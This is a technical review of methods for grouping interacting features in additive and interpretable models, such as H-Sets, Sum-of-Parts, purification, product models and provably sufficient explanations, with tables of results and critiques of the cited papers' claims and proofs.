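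The version published in 2025 adds a user study that, according to Xu and colleagues, "suggests that iShap is perceived as more interpretable and trustworthy". These perceptions are weaker evidence than a test of what people learned from the explanations, because people can find an explanation clear without understanding the model better.

Exact search handled up to 32 features in an hour, and greedy search handled hundreds. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, so grouping pixels requires another approach.

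### Groups of pixels

*H-Sets* (2026) grows groups of pixels from second derivatives, in these steps:

1. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model.
2. Start from the pixel with the highest score under Integrated Gradients, an older method that scores each pixel separately.
3. Calculate the second derivative of the class score for that pixel paired with every other pixel, and add those above a threshold of 0.5.
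4. Continue from the added pixels until the set reaches its limit, 2,000 pixels for general photographs and 3,000 for birds.
5. Repeat from a pixel in another region until there are five sets.

The threshold applies to the second derivative itself, not its absolute value. Two pixels that substitute for each other have a negative second derivative, so the method leaves that pair out no matter how strongly the two interact. In the published pseudocode, the regions affect only the choice of starting pixels, and a set can grow beyond its region.

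To score a set of pixels, the method moves the image from a baseline to its actual values and measures how steeply the output changes in the direction of those pixels. It does this for many random subsets of the set and adds up the absolute values. Small subsets and single pixels also count, so a set can score high without any interaction. Scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a set is evidence for or against a class. The paper also states that the scores sum to at most the change in the model's output, which is impossible when the output falls.

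The table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and CUB, a collection of bird photographs, for four networks each. The measure, ROAD, replaces the highest-scored pixels with noisy estimates and records how much accuracy the network loses. Higher values mean that the method picked pixels the network relies on. The last column comes from a version of H-Sets that starts from random pixels instead of those with high Integrated Gradients scores:

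| Data and network | Integrated Gradients | ArchDetect with ArchAttribute | H-Sets | H-Sets, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
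| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

H-Sets has the highest value in every row. But with random starting pixels, it does no better than Integrated Gradients in five of the eight rows, so a good part of its success comes from the single-pixel method that normally chooses its starting pixels. On the bird photographs, grouping adds only 0.02 to 0.05 to that method's result. ROAD tests whether the chosen pixels affect the network's prediction, not whether they interact.

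The method took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 8 to 14 seconds for ArchDetect with ArchAttribute and at most 0.25 seconds for Integrated Gradients. It does not yet work for vision transformers, which process each image as a sequence of patches.

### A model that predicts from groups

All of these methods describe a model from outside, so their groups may not match what the model does. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, make the groups part of the prediction. They start from a trained network, the backbone, and leave it unchanged. The new model computes

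f(x) = c₁ h(x on group 1) + … + cₘ h(x on group m)

where h is the backbone and c₁ to cₘ are weights. A prediction takes three steps:

1. A group generator takes the whole input and produces up to 20 groups. It uses attention, which scores every feature, and each group keeps the top 20% of the features. For a photograph cut into 196 patches, that is about 39 patches per group.
2. The backbone makes a separate prediction from each group, with the rest of the input blanked out.
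3. A group selector gives each group a weight. The weights add up to 1, and many are exactly zero, so a reader has only a few groups to look at.

If three groups predict 4, 1 and −2 for "beagle" and their weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the model's output is 2.8 + 0.3 = 3.1. Groups can overlap, and they differ from one input to the next. Training adjusts the generator and the selector using only the correct answer for each input, so nobody has to label the groups. The method works with any backbone that gradients can pass through, but each prediction takes 20 runs of the backbone instead of one.

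### Why single features are not enough

You and colleagues support the design with a theorem about explanations that score each feature separately. They start from a blank input, in which every feature is zero, and insert the actual values of a set S of features. The insertion error is the gap between the change in the target function f* and the total score of the groups that lie entirely within S:

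| f*(x on S) − f*(0) − (sum of scores of groups inside S) |

The total insertion error adds this up over all possible sets S. The paper's example is a polynomial whose features form three sets of equal size, S₁, S₂ and S₃. One term multiplies all the features in S₁ and S₂, and the other multiplies all those in S₂ and S₃. With three features, the polynomial is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃.

Suppose all three features equal 1. Scores of 0, 1 and 0 for x₁, x₂ and x₃ give a total error of 2, the lowest possible with single-feature scores. The errors are at {x₂}, where the score is 1 but the function is 0, and at {x₁, x₂, x₃}, where the score is 1 but the function is 2. With the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} and a score of 1 for each, the error is zero for all eight sets.

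You et al. prove the corresponding result for any polynomial. If its terms involve m different sets of features, m groups are enough for zero insertion error. They also prove a lower bound on the error of single-feature scores for the two-term polynomial, but they compute the bound's size numerically, for up to 20 features. They fit a curve to these values and conjecture that the error grows exponentially with the number of features d.

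We can prove this conjecture using the mixed difference. We pick one feature from S₁ and one from S₂, then insert all the other features of S₁ and S₂ and any selection from S₃. The polynomial's mixed difference in the two chosen features is then 1, whereas single-feature scores always have a mixed difference of 0, so the errors at the four corners must add up to at least 1. S₃ has 2^(d/3) possible selections, each with its own four corners, so the total error is at least 2^(d/3).

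But the number of sets S grows much faster, as 2^d. Scoring every feature as zero gives a total error of only 2 × 2^(d/3). For 18 features, that is 128 over 262,144 sets, or less than 0.0005 per set. The exponential growth occurs because the number of sets grows, not because the error on each one does.

Single-feature scores do worse on a deletion test. The target here is the product of all the features, so removing any of them brings it to zero. For 20 features, the curve that You and colleagues fitted implies an average error of about 0.18 per set.

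They conclude that single-feature models cannot be accurate when features are "correlated", by which they mean that the target multiplies the features together. This report calls such features interacting. The theorem is about how well the scores for one input describe altered versions of that input, not how accurately a model predicts.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training finds the right groups, or that the model allows groups large enough. For example, a product of all the features needs one group with every feature, but a Sum-of-Parts group contains only a fifth of them.

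### Accuracy compared with the backbone

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. On ImageNet-S, it identifies the main object in a photograph. On CosmoGrid, it estimates two physical constants from simulated maps of matter in the universe. On MultiRC, it predicts whether an answer to a question about a text is correct.

For comparison, they took the top 20% of features according to various explanation methods and gave the backbone only those. They also included FRESH, which selects a single group from a transformer's own attention scores. Lower is better throughout:

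| Data and measure | Backbone, whole input | Sum-of-Parts | Shapley values | ArchDetect with ArchAttribute | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S, error rate | 0.097 | 0.267 | 0.306 | 0.526 | 0.537 |
| CosmoGrid, squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.069 | not applicable |
| MultiRC, error rate | 0.318 | 0.366 | 0.455 | 0.515 | 0.386 |

Sum-of-Parts does better than these alternatives on all three tasks, though another explanation method, RISE, matches its error of 0.366 on MultiRC. Its error is still nearly three times the backbone's on the photographs and the maps. On MultiRC it is about five percentage points higher, but the backbone itself is wrong almost a third of the time there.

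The comparison somewhat favors Sum-of-Parts, because it combines up to 20 groups, which together can cover much more of the input than the single group the alternatives use. On ImageNet-S, its accuracy stopped improving at five groups. With two groups, its error was about 0.33, which is six percentage points higher than with five and slightly worse than the error with a single group chosen by Shapley values.

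The groups tended to follow the objects in the photographs. To measure the overlap, You and colleagues divided the area shared by group and object by the area covered by at least one of them. The overlap averaged 0.63, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative. The object also made up a larger share of the groups when the prediction was right (64.9%) than when it was wrong (57.3%), which suggests that some errors come from relying on the background.

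You and colleagues worked with physicists to classify the groups on the cosmological maps as voids (large regions with little matter) or clusters (small regions with a lot). When the model estimated the average density of matter, voids had an average weight of 50.7% and clusters 34.0%. An earlier study of such networks also found that voids matter most on maps with little noise.

### Whether the sum is really additive

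Sum-of-Parts outputs a sum, and each term shows exactly how much its group contributed to that prediction. It is still not an additive model as defined at the start, where changing one feature affects only that feature's component. The group generator takes the whole input, so changing a patch can alter groups that do not contain it. The weights also depend on all the groups, because they have to add up to 1.

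A small example shows that an interaction can arise entirely in the weights. Let there be two 0/1 features, each in a group of its own. Suppose that group 1 always predicts 1 and group 2 always predicts 0, so the groups' predictions contain no information at all. The selector gives each group a raw score based on that group alone and then converts the raw scores into weights. With two groups, the rule makes the weight of group 1 equal to (1 + its raw score − the other raw score)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. The raw scores in the table lead to the following predictions:

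| x₁ | x₂ | Raw score, group 1 | Raw score, group 2 | Weight of group 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction is the logical AND of the two features, with a mixed difference of 1, although no group contains both. For the input (1, 1), the explanation would be that group 1 contributed everything and group 2 nothing, but changing x₂ to 0 would change the prediction from 1 to 0. The contributions are therefore exact for this input, but they do not show what would happen if part of it changed.

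You et al. tested for a related danger, that the generator might classify the image itself and encode the answer in the shapes of the groups. They trained separate classifiers to name the object from the outlines of the groups alone. With about 1,000 classes, guessing is right about 0.1% of the time. A convolutional network reached 0.10% accuracy with the outlines from Sum-of-Parts, compared with 13.40% with those from FullGrad, another explanation method. A linear classifier reached 2.62% with the Sum-of-Parts outlines, about 26 times the rate of guessing, but it did about as well with the outlines from most of the other methods.

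This is fairly good evidence that the outlines do not reveal the class, but the test does not cover the weights. In the AND example, the groups never change, so their outlines contain no information and would pass the test, even though the weights produce the entire interaction. A more direct test would change the patches in one group, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and measure how much the other groups' weights change.

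## Reading a component with several features

People can read a grouped model only if they can read its components. A component with one feature can be plotted as a curve and a component with two as a heat map, but no single plot shows everything about a component with three or more. If we divide each feature into ten bins, a component has 10 values with one feature, 100 with two and 1,000 with three. A larger component is therefore harder to read, and its values are less certain because each is estimated from fewer cases.

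### Slices and conditional curves

Heat maps keep pairwise models interpretable, according to *InstaSHAP* (2025), but showing three features this way takes ten heat maps, one for each bin of the third feature, and showing four features takes 100.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) reduces the number of plots by drawing only the slices that apply to one case. For bike hire on a winter weekend, it first draws the average prediction by hour for all the data, and this curve peaks at rush hour. It then limits the data to weekends, when the peak moves to the afternoon, and finally to weekends in winter. Colours mark what changed at each step.

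The tool averages predictions for real cases, so it never needs predictions for impossible combinations, such as a July day in winter. Each slice contains at least 50 cases, so for rare combinations the tool has to include less similar ones. Real cases also differ in features other than the chosen ones. For example, winter weekends are colder, so the last curve mixes the effect of season with that of temperature.

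Another option is to keep one plot per feature and draw several curves in it. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* introduces CALM, a model of this kind. In its simplest version for bike hire, the hour has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8 a.m. it adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The model's error is 74 with up to two curves per feature, 62 with four and 57 with eight, compared with 100 for an additive model and 55 for a pairwise one. But eight curves are too many to read at a glance, according to the paper.

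Even two curves can leave out part of a feature's effect. In the simplest version, temperature has one curve before 6:30 a.m. and another after, so moving the hour past 6:30 raises the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve shows.

### How well people read the plots

The same paper reports a test in which 25 people, about half of them self-rated as advanced or expert in machine learning, answered questions about how a change of hour affects predicted bike hire. They did this once using CALM's curves and once using a pairwise model's curve and heat maps. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with the pairwise model's plots. The gap was wider among the 13 more experienced participants, who got 65% and 31% right.

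Each of the overall percentages averages only two questions. One asked how long it takes for the hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, and 40% answered correctly with the curves but 12% with the heat maps. The question was multiple choice, so if it had eight options or fewer, random guessing would have scored at least as well as participants did with the heat maps. Scores on the other question were much closer, at 68% with the curves and 56% with the heat maps. The order may also have favoured the curves, because everyone saw them first, after a warm-up with curves on a simpler model.

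The heat maps were difficult partly because there were so many. In the pairwise model, the effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven heat maps, and a reader had to add them up. The study therefore shows more about overlapping components than about a single group of two features, which has only one heat map.

Single curves can also be hard to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) used 144 plots to ask 57 people how much mental effort different curves took to read. They found that a simple model could predict the perceived effort from the number of kinks in a curve alone. Perceived effort is not the same as accuracy, but the result suggests that the number of features alone is a crude measure of a model's readability.

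### Moving effects into and out of a component

A reader who looks at a shared component usually wants to know what each feature does by itself. The predictions alone do not settle this. Take the product x₁x₂, which we can write in both of these ways:

x₁x₂ = −1 + x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)

x₁x₂ = −1 − x₁ − x₂ + (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1)

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, both give 6. But x₁ has a rising effect of its own in the first version and a falling one in the second. The joint term makes up the difference. Both come from a general formula in Lengerich and colleagues, which works for any constants a and b:

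x₁x₂ = −ab + bx₁ + ax₂ + (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b)

The ambiguity also affects how important an interaction seems. Lengerich and colleagues consider x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ for independent standard normal features. In this form, the interaction x₁x₂ accounts for a third of the variance, but the same function can be written as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which seems to contain only an interaction.

When groups are disjoint, this problem arises only if someone tries to divide a component further. But if components overlap, it affects the fitted curves themselves, so training the same model twice may produce different curves, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

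### Purification

The functional ANOVA removes the ambiguity by leaving in each joint effect only what smaller effects cannot explain. Lengerich and colleagues call this purification. Their algorithm works on any model whose components are tables of values, which includes models built from decision trees. For a pair of features, it takes these steps:

1. Give every cell of the table a weight that represents how common that combination of values is.
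2. Calculate the weighted average of each row, subtract it from the row, and add it to the separate effect of the feature that defines the rows.
3. Do the same for the columns and the other feature.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every row and column averages zero.
5. Move the average of each single-feature effect into the constant.

For larger components, the algorithm starts with the tables that have the most features and moves their averages into tables with fewer features, without changing the predictions at any step.

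Here is the table for x₁x₂ when x₁ is 0 or 2, x₂ is −1 or 3, and all four combinations are equally common:

| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 2 | −2 | 6 | 2 |

Subtracting the row averages leaves 0 and 0 in the top row, and −4 and 4 in the bottom row. The columns now average −2 and 2. Subtracting the column averages leaves 2 and −2 in the top row, and −2 and 2 in the bottom row, so every row and column averages zero. The purified effect of raising x₁ from 0 to 2 is therefore an increase of 2.

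Now suppose that x₂ is −1 in nine cases out of ten, whatever the value of x₁. The bottom row then averages 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 6 = −1.2, so the purified effect of raising x₁ is a decrease of 1.2, even though only the data have changed and the function is the same. The two formulas for x₁x₂ above can likewise both be correct, depending on the data. If the features are independent, then apart from constants, the first formula is the purified form when both features average 1, and the second is the purified form when both average −1.

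With equal weights, one pass over the rows and columns is enough. With other weights, the process can be slow if the features are strongly correlated. If two 0/1 features agree in 98% of cases, a pass can remove as little as 4% of what remains to be moved, although Lengerich and colleagues state that every pass removes at least half.

### How purification changed a clinical curve

Lengerich and colleagues tried purification on models that predict deaths in intensive care from the MIMIC-III records. One of these, the pairwise model of Lou and colleagues, fits the single-feature curves before it adds any pairs, so its curves should already contain most of the separate effects. Purification did not visibly change the curve for age, but it considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. That feature appeared in many of the model's interactions, and their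 heat maps had contained part of its separate effect.

The new curve also depended on the weights. Lengerich and colleagues compared equal weights for all combinations, weights based on the frequencies in the data, and the sum of the two. The three curves differ around a level of 50, so a doctor looking for the level at which risk rises could get a different answer from each. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the data the right choice, but it is seldom known and hard to estimate.

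The effect of purification was easier to judge on California house prices. Before purification, the joint effect of latitude and longitude in a boosted-tree model put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, but this artefact disappeared afterwards.

Purified curves can be less smooth than the originals. Purification doesn't change the model's predictions, so the extra detail must already have been in the joint components. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that tree-based models estimate interactions too noisily.

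Correlated features are hard to interpret even when their curves are well defined. Zhang and colleagues used the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, where each feature's separate term slopes down but the minimum slopes up. They gave the features a correlation of 0.9 and trained neural additive models with a penalty on correlation between the curves. With stronger penalties, the curves were less correlated but still depended on each other non-linearly, so each feature's contribution remained unclear.

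### Effects that disappear in an average

A purified single-feature curve is an average over the other features, and opposite effects can cancel in an average. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, demonstrate this with the function

x₁² x₂ (1 + x₃)

where the features are independent and x₂ and x₃ both average −1. When x₂ is −1, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 lowers the output by 4 if x₃ is 0, and raises it by 4 if x₃ is −2. Since 1 + x₃ averages zero, these effects cancel, and the average curve for x₁ is completely flat. Liu and Hiabu trained several kinds of model on 100,000 simulated cases, and all of them gave a nearly flat curve for x₁.

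The effect missing from the curve does appear in the full decomposition. The functional ANOVA gives x₁ and x₃ a joint effect of −(x₁² − 1)(1 + x₃), which a heat map would show clearly. The joint effect of x₁ and x₂ is zero, so a reader who looked only at the heat map for those two features would conclude that x₁ does nothing.

Drawing a separate line for each case instead of an average can reveal such cancellation. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced these individual conditional expectation plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). Here they would show parabolas opening upwards for some cases and downwards for others. The lines show that x₁ interacts with another feature, but not which one.

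### Sums of products

Liu and Hiabu propose a different kind of model, Tensor Separation Learning, which multiplies single-feature functions instead of adding them. It is a sum of stages, and each stage is the difference of two products:

λ₊ p₁(x₁) p₂(x₂) p₃(x₃) … − λ₋ q₁(x₁) q₂(x₂) q₃(x₃) …

Each p and q is a positive function of one feature, and λ₊ and λ₋ are constants. For three features with ten bins each, a stage has 60 function values, compared with 1,000 for a full table. Liu and Hiabu use the products for the whole model, but the same form could describe a single group's component.

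Because the factors in each product are positive, averaging cannot erase any of them. Averaging p₁(x₁)p₂(x₂)p₃(x₃) over x₂ and x₃ multiplies p₁ by a positive number, so the average curve has the shape of p₁. If the factors could take either sign, that number could be zero. The difference between the two products can still average to zero, so Liu and Hiabu plot the two products separately.

"Grouping Interacting Features in Additive Models" also rewrites each pair of functions as two more readable quantities. The backbone, √(pq), measures how much a feature scales the stage up or down. The tilt, ½ log(p/q), measures whether the feature gives more weight to the positive or the negative product. If p is 8, q is 2 and all other factors equal 1, the stage contributes 6, the backbone is 4 and the tilt is about 0.69. In the example with the flat curve, the backbone for x₁ recovered the parabola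 and the tilt was small, so x₁ affects the size of the output, while x₃ mainly determines its sign.

To fit the model, the algorithm repeatedly splits the range of one feature and rescales the values on either side of the split. Each new stage fits what the earlier stages left unexplained, and the algorithm then re-estimates all the constants together.

Liu and Hiabu tested the method on 27 regression datasets. The table shows the prediction errors on five of them. The explainable boosting machine is the tree-based additive model with pairs from earlier, and XGBoost has no comparable limit on interactions:

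| Data | Explainable boosting machine | Products, up to 2 stages | Products, up to 10 stages | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mobility | 20.21 | 9.87 | 9.48 | 17.65 |
| Miami house prices | 91,777 | 94,467 | 89,693 | 82,325 |
| California house prices | 48,866 | 54,558 | 49,376 | 44,971 |
| Fish toxicity | 0.947 | 1.166 | 1.114 | 1.005 |
| Red wine quality | 0.599 | 0.621 | 0.644 | 0.559 |

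The advantage on the social mobility data is large because those data are known to be additive on a logarithmic scale. An additive model with a logarithmic link might therefore do equally well there.

Among the interpretable models, Tensor Separation Learning and the explainable boosting machine were each best on five of the 27 datasets. A model from 2009, also a sum of products but with smoother functions, was best on 13. Each result comes from one split of the data and has no confidence interval, so small differences mean little.

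More stages usually improve accuracy but make the model harder to read. With ten features, two stages have 40 curves and ten stages have 200. The stages also have to be read together. On California house prices, the first stage has high values at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. Multiplying the longitude and latitude curves also gives high prices in the desert, where the longitude of Los Angeles crosses the latitude of the Bay Area, and a second stage subtracts the excess.

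Liu and Hiabu name unstable representations as the main limitation. If two features are always both low or both high in the data, we can double the first feature's curve at low values and halve the second's without changing any prediction for those data, even though both curves look different. Noise can also make different sets of curves fit almost equally well. In one of their experiments, fits to resampled data settled on two distinct versions of the same stage. Liu and Hiabu average only fits that resemble each other, but the curves can still vary between random seeds. They also find the method less useful for mostly additive problems, for which they consider the explainable boosting machine the stronger choice.

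*Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) uses products more sparingly, in a model for networks. It represents the interaction between a node's feature and a motif (a small pattern of connections) as the product of a curve for the feature and a curve for the motif. With ten features and ten motifs, 20 curves replace 100 heat maps. The paper justifies this on the grounds that people can keep track of only a small number of items at once. However, a feature's interaction curve must have the same shape for every motif, differing only by a factor.

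### Testing whether an interaction has a simple shape

Before replacing a heat map with curves, a modeller has to know whether the interaction is simple enough. SAILS, the detector that Heiß and colleagues built from local changes in a model's predictions, includes a test for this. It distinguishes three kinds of interaction between xⱼ and xₗ, after removing their separate effects:

- A linear interaction is xⱼ, shifted to average zero, times a function of xₗ.
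- A product interaction is a function of xⱼ times a function of xₗ, so linear interactions are a special case.
- Anything else needs a more general plot.

The test starts from the curves SAILS has already fitted, one for each interval of xⱼ. Each curve shows how the effect of a small increase in xⱼ varies with xₗ. For 2x₁x₂², the rate of change with respect to x₁ is 2x₂², so the curve is the same in every interval of x₁. For x₁² exp(x₃), the rate is 2x₁ exp(x₃), so the curve at x₁ = 0.5 is twice the curve at 0.25. For sin(πx₁x₄), the shape of the curve changes with x₁.

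To test for a linear interaction, SAILS fits one common curve to all the intervals and calculates how much of the variation it explains. To test for a product, it first divides each curve by its value at a fixed reference point, which removes differences in scale, and then fits the common curve. The interaction passes the test if the common curve explains at least 90% of the variation. The reader then needs only one curve for xₗ instead of one for each interval, although for a general product this curve shows the shape but not the scale.

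Heiß and colleagues tried this on simulated functions with known interactions. With independent features and only pairwise interactions, the tests classified every type correctly. Correlation affected the linear test only modestly, but the product test missed a true product between correlated features. At a correlation of about 0.85, the product test could not run because no reference point lay within the range of every curve. Adding a three-way interaction also made the product test fail, even for features outside that interaction. Both tests rarely misclassified a complicated interaction as simple, so passing a test is more informative than failing it.

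SAILS examines pairs of features, so it cannot establish that a component with three features is a single product. Real interactions may also be too complicated to pass the test for a product. In the model of electricity use in Tetouan, none of the six interactions with solar radiation passed, although the one with wind speed came close at 88.9%. The interaction with temperature shows why one curve would not be enough. Low radiation raised predicted consumption on cold days, probably because people needed both light and heating, while high radiation raised it on hot days, when they needed cooling.

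## Group size and the cost of guaranteed explanations

Plots describe a component over its whole range, but a loan applicant may only want to know which details settled one decision. A sufficient explanation is a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the same prediction however the other features vary within a stated range. If income and debt are a sufficient explanation for a refusal, no change to the applicant's age or job within that range would lead to an approval.

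The full list of features is always a sufficient explanation, so the aim is to find a short one. An explanation is irreducible if dropping any of its features breaks the guarantee, and smallest if no other sufficient explanation has fewer features. Suppose an additive model approves applicants who score at least 0, and one applicant scores 3.5. Within the allowed range, income can lower the score by up to 3, and three other features by up to 1 each. Fixing income alone is sufficient, because the other three can lower the score by only 3 in total. Fixing those three and leaving income free is also sufficient. This second explanation is irreducible, because also freeing any one of the three could lower the score by 4, but it has three features while the smallest has one.

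The usual greedy search starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. Each attempt requires a query to a verifier, a program that proves whether any input in the range would change the prediction. The resulting explanation is irreducible, but its length depends on the order of the attempts. Finding the smallest explanation of an ordinary neural network can take an exponential number of these queries, and each query is NP-hard.

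### Additive models

In a neural additive model, ranking the features replaces most of the search. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, do this in three steps:

1. For each feature, bracket the lowest value its component can reach within the range. The verifier checks whether the component always stays above the midpoint of the bracket, and the answer halves the bracket.
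2. Stop when the brackets are narrow enough to rank the features by how far each can push the score towards the other class.
3. Fix the most harmful features, and use a binary search to find the smallest number that guarantees the prediction.

With 1,000 features, the third step takes about ten queries on the whole model. Most of the work is in the first step, which runs in parallel on small networks with one input each. If two features are almost equally harmful, ranking them takes many halvings. Even then, the total number of queries grows at most linearly with the length of the model's description if the networks use ReLU units.

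On breast cancer data, this method needed 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds, while greedy search needed more than 16 features and took more than 600 seconds. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, the method needed 5.6 features, compared with 15.6 for greedy search in a fixed order and 9.5 for greedy search that tried the least sensitive features first. It was slower on HELOC, taking 318 seconds compared with 146 and 250 for the two greedy searches.

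Bassan and colleagues also replaced each query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of the feature. This took under seven seconds and gave shorter explanations, but the verifier could confirm only 25% of them on HELOC and 31% on another credit dataset. A narrow dip between two samples is enough to break the guarantee, and a plotted curve can miss such a dip too.

The difficulty of finding the smallest explanation also depends on the type of component. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) proved in *Additive Models Explained* that it takes polynomial time if each feature has a small, fixed set of possible values, because a program can try every value. It also takes polynomial time for continuous features if the components are splines, because a formula gives their lowest points. The problem is hard with neural components and continuous features, but it can still be solved with a polynomial number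 of verification queries. According to a result in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), a polynomial number of queries is probably not enough for ordinary networks. The 2025 paper left open how hard the problem is for additive models with some interactions, which fall between these extremes.

### Why interactions make the search harder

Interactions make it impossible to rank features one by one. Suppose a component's value stays the same when either x₁ or x₂ changes alone, but drops by 4 when both change. If the explanation fixes one of them, leaving the other free doesn't lower the value, so the possible drop depends on the whole set of free features.

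Refaeli and colleagues state that this makes the problem as hard as it is for an unrestricted network, even if each component has at most a constant number of features. A verification query searches for an input that changes the prediction. Finding a small explanation means searching for a small set of features for which no such input exists, which puts one search inside another. Problems with this structure form the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Under standard assumptions, the hardest problems in this class cannot be solved with a polynomial number of verification queries.

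The printed proof has a gap. It starts from a logic problem in which every clause has a bounded number of variables and one clause contains all of them, so the whole problem has a bounded number of variables and is easy. But another construction gives the result, and it shows that components of three features are enough. Take a game in which one player sets the switches u₁ to uₘ and an opponent then sets a second group of switches, v. The first player wins if at least one condition on a list holds, where each condition requires up to three switches to be in stated positions. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. An additive model can copy the game:

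- Each uᵢ becomes two 0/1 features, aᵢ for "on" and bᵢ for "off", which both equal 1 in the case at hand. Each switch in v becomes one feature.
- Each condition becomes a component that adds 1 if the condition holds.
- Each pair aᵢ, bᵢ has a component that adds 1 if both are 1 and subtracts a very large number if both are 0.
- The constant is −1/2, and the model predicts "yes" if the total is at least 0.

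A sufficient explanation with at most m features has to fix exactly one feature in every pair, because if it left both features of a pair free, setting them to 0 would flip the prediction. The choice of which features to fix sets all the uᵢ and leaves every v free. In the worst case, the free feature in each pair is 0, and the score is −1/2 plus the number of conditions that hold. The guarantee therefore holds exactly when the first player's choice beats every reply.

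All the features in this construction are 0 or 1. Without interactions, finding the smallest explanation for such features takes only polynomial time, so the difficulty here comes entirely from the interactions.

### Separate copies of a shared feature

To avoid the nested search, Refaeli and colleagues first use a stricter guarantee. A set of features is strongly sufficient if the prediction holds even when every component may choose its own values for the free features. Their example has three 0/1 features, the components f₁₂(x₁, x₂) and f₂₃(x₂, x₃), and the input (1, 0, 1). Suppose we fix x₁ and x₃ and leave x₂ free:

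| x₂ | f₁₂(1, x₂) | f₂₃(x₂, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 either way, so fixing x₁ and x₃ is sufficient. Under the stricter notion, x₂ can be 0 in f₁₂ and 1 in f₂₃, which gives a score of −2 − 2 = −4, so the set fails. No real input has two values of x₂, so the stricter test rejects a valid explanation. It never accepts an invalid one, because it also covers every case in which the terms use the same value for each shared feature.

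The stricter notion has the advantage of letting us examine each component separately. For every subset of a component's features, the algorithm calculates the furthest the component can push the score towards the other class when those features are free. A set is strongly sufficient exactly when the amounts for the features it leaves free add up, across components, to no more than the score's distance from the decision boundary. In the example, freeing x₂ lets f₁₂ push the score by 0 and f₂₃ by 5, which is more than the distance of 1.

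A standard optimization program then finds the smallest set that meets this condition. The verifier gives only a lower and an upper bound on each loss, so the algorithm solves the problem twice, once with the lower bounds and once with the upper bounds. If both solutions have the same size, it stops. Otherwise it halves the gap between the bounds and tries again. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the length of the model's description.

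### Merging components into groups

The stricter notion fails in the example only because two components share x₂. Adding them gives a single component, G(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃), with one copy of x₂. G equals 1 for both values of x₂, so freeing x₂ no longer changes the result, and the algorithm accepts the set.

Refaeli and colleagues merge overlapping components until none share a feature. The resulting groups are the connected components of the interaction graph, and the model's predictions stay the same. Because each feature now appears in only one group, it has no separate copies that could take different values. Strong and ordinary sufficiency are therefore equivalent, and the algorithm finds the smallest ordinary explanation.

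With grouping, the amount of computation depends on the size of each group. A group of s features has 2ˢ − 1 non-empty subsets, and the method must find lower and upper bounds on the loss for each one. A group of four has 15 subsets, a group of ten has 1,023 and a group of 20 has more than a million. Larger groups also make each query harder, because it covers a larger network with more free inputs. One large group can therefore make the calculation impossible, even though many small groups need little computation.

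Disjoint groups also make it possible to answer the reverse question of how few features have to change to flip the prediction. The stricter notion cannot be used to answer it when components overlap. In the example, no value of x₂ flips the prediction, even though the score of −4 suggests that changing x₂ would.

### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues tested the method on nine tabular datasets, using pairwise models whose merged groups stayed small. They standardized the continuous features and used a perturbation radius of 0.1, so a continuous feature could move by a tenth of a standard deviation. The table compares their method with greedy search in a fixed order and in order of sensitivity. Sizes are average percentages of the features, and times are average seconds per case:

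| Data (number of features) | Size: smallest, fixed order, sensitivity | Time: smallest, fixed order, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC (22) | 21.1, 55.2, 62.3 | 710, 2,991, 3,216 |
| German Credit (20) | 31.3, 66.3, 54.8 | 216, 3,064, 1,620 |
| COMPAS, criminal records (13) | 19.7, 31.5, 23.7 | 40, 1,334, 168 |
| Adult, incomes (14) | 19.5, 25.7, 23.7 | 867, 1,070, 1,090 |
| Bike Sharing (12) | 23.5, 29.1, 32.7 | 243, 582, 2,216 |
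| Heart Disease (13) | 18.9, 24.5, 24.9 | 183, 921, 1,445 |
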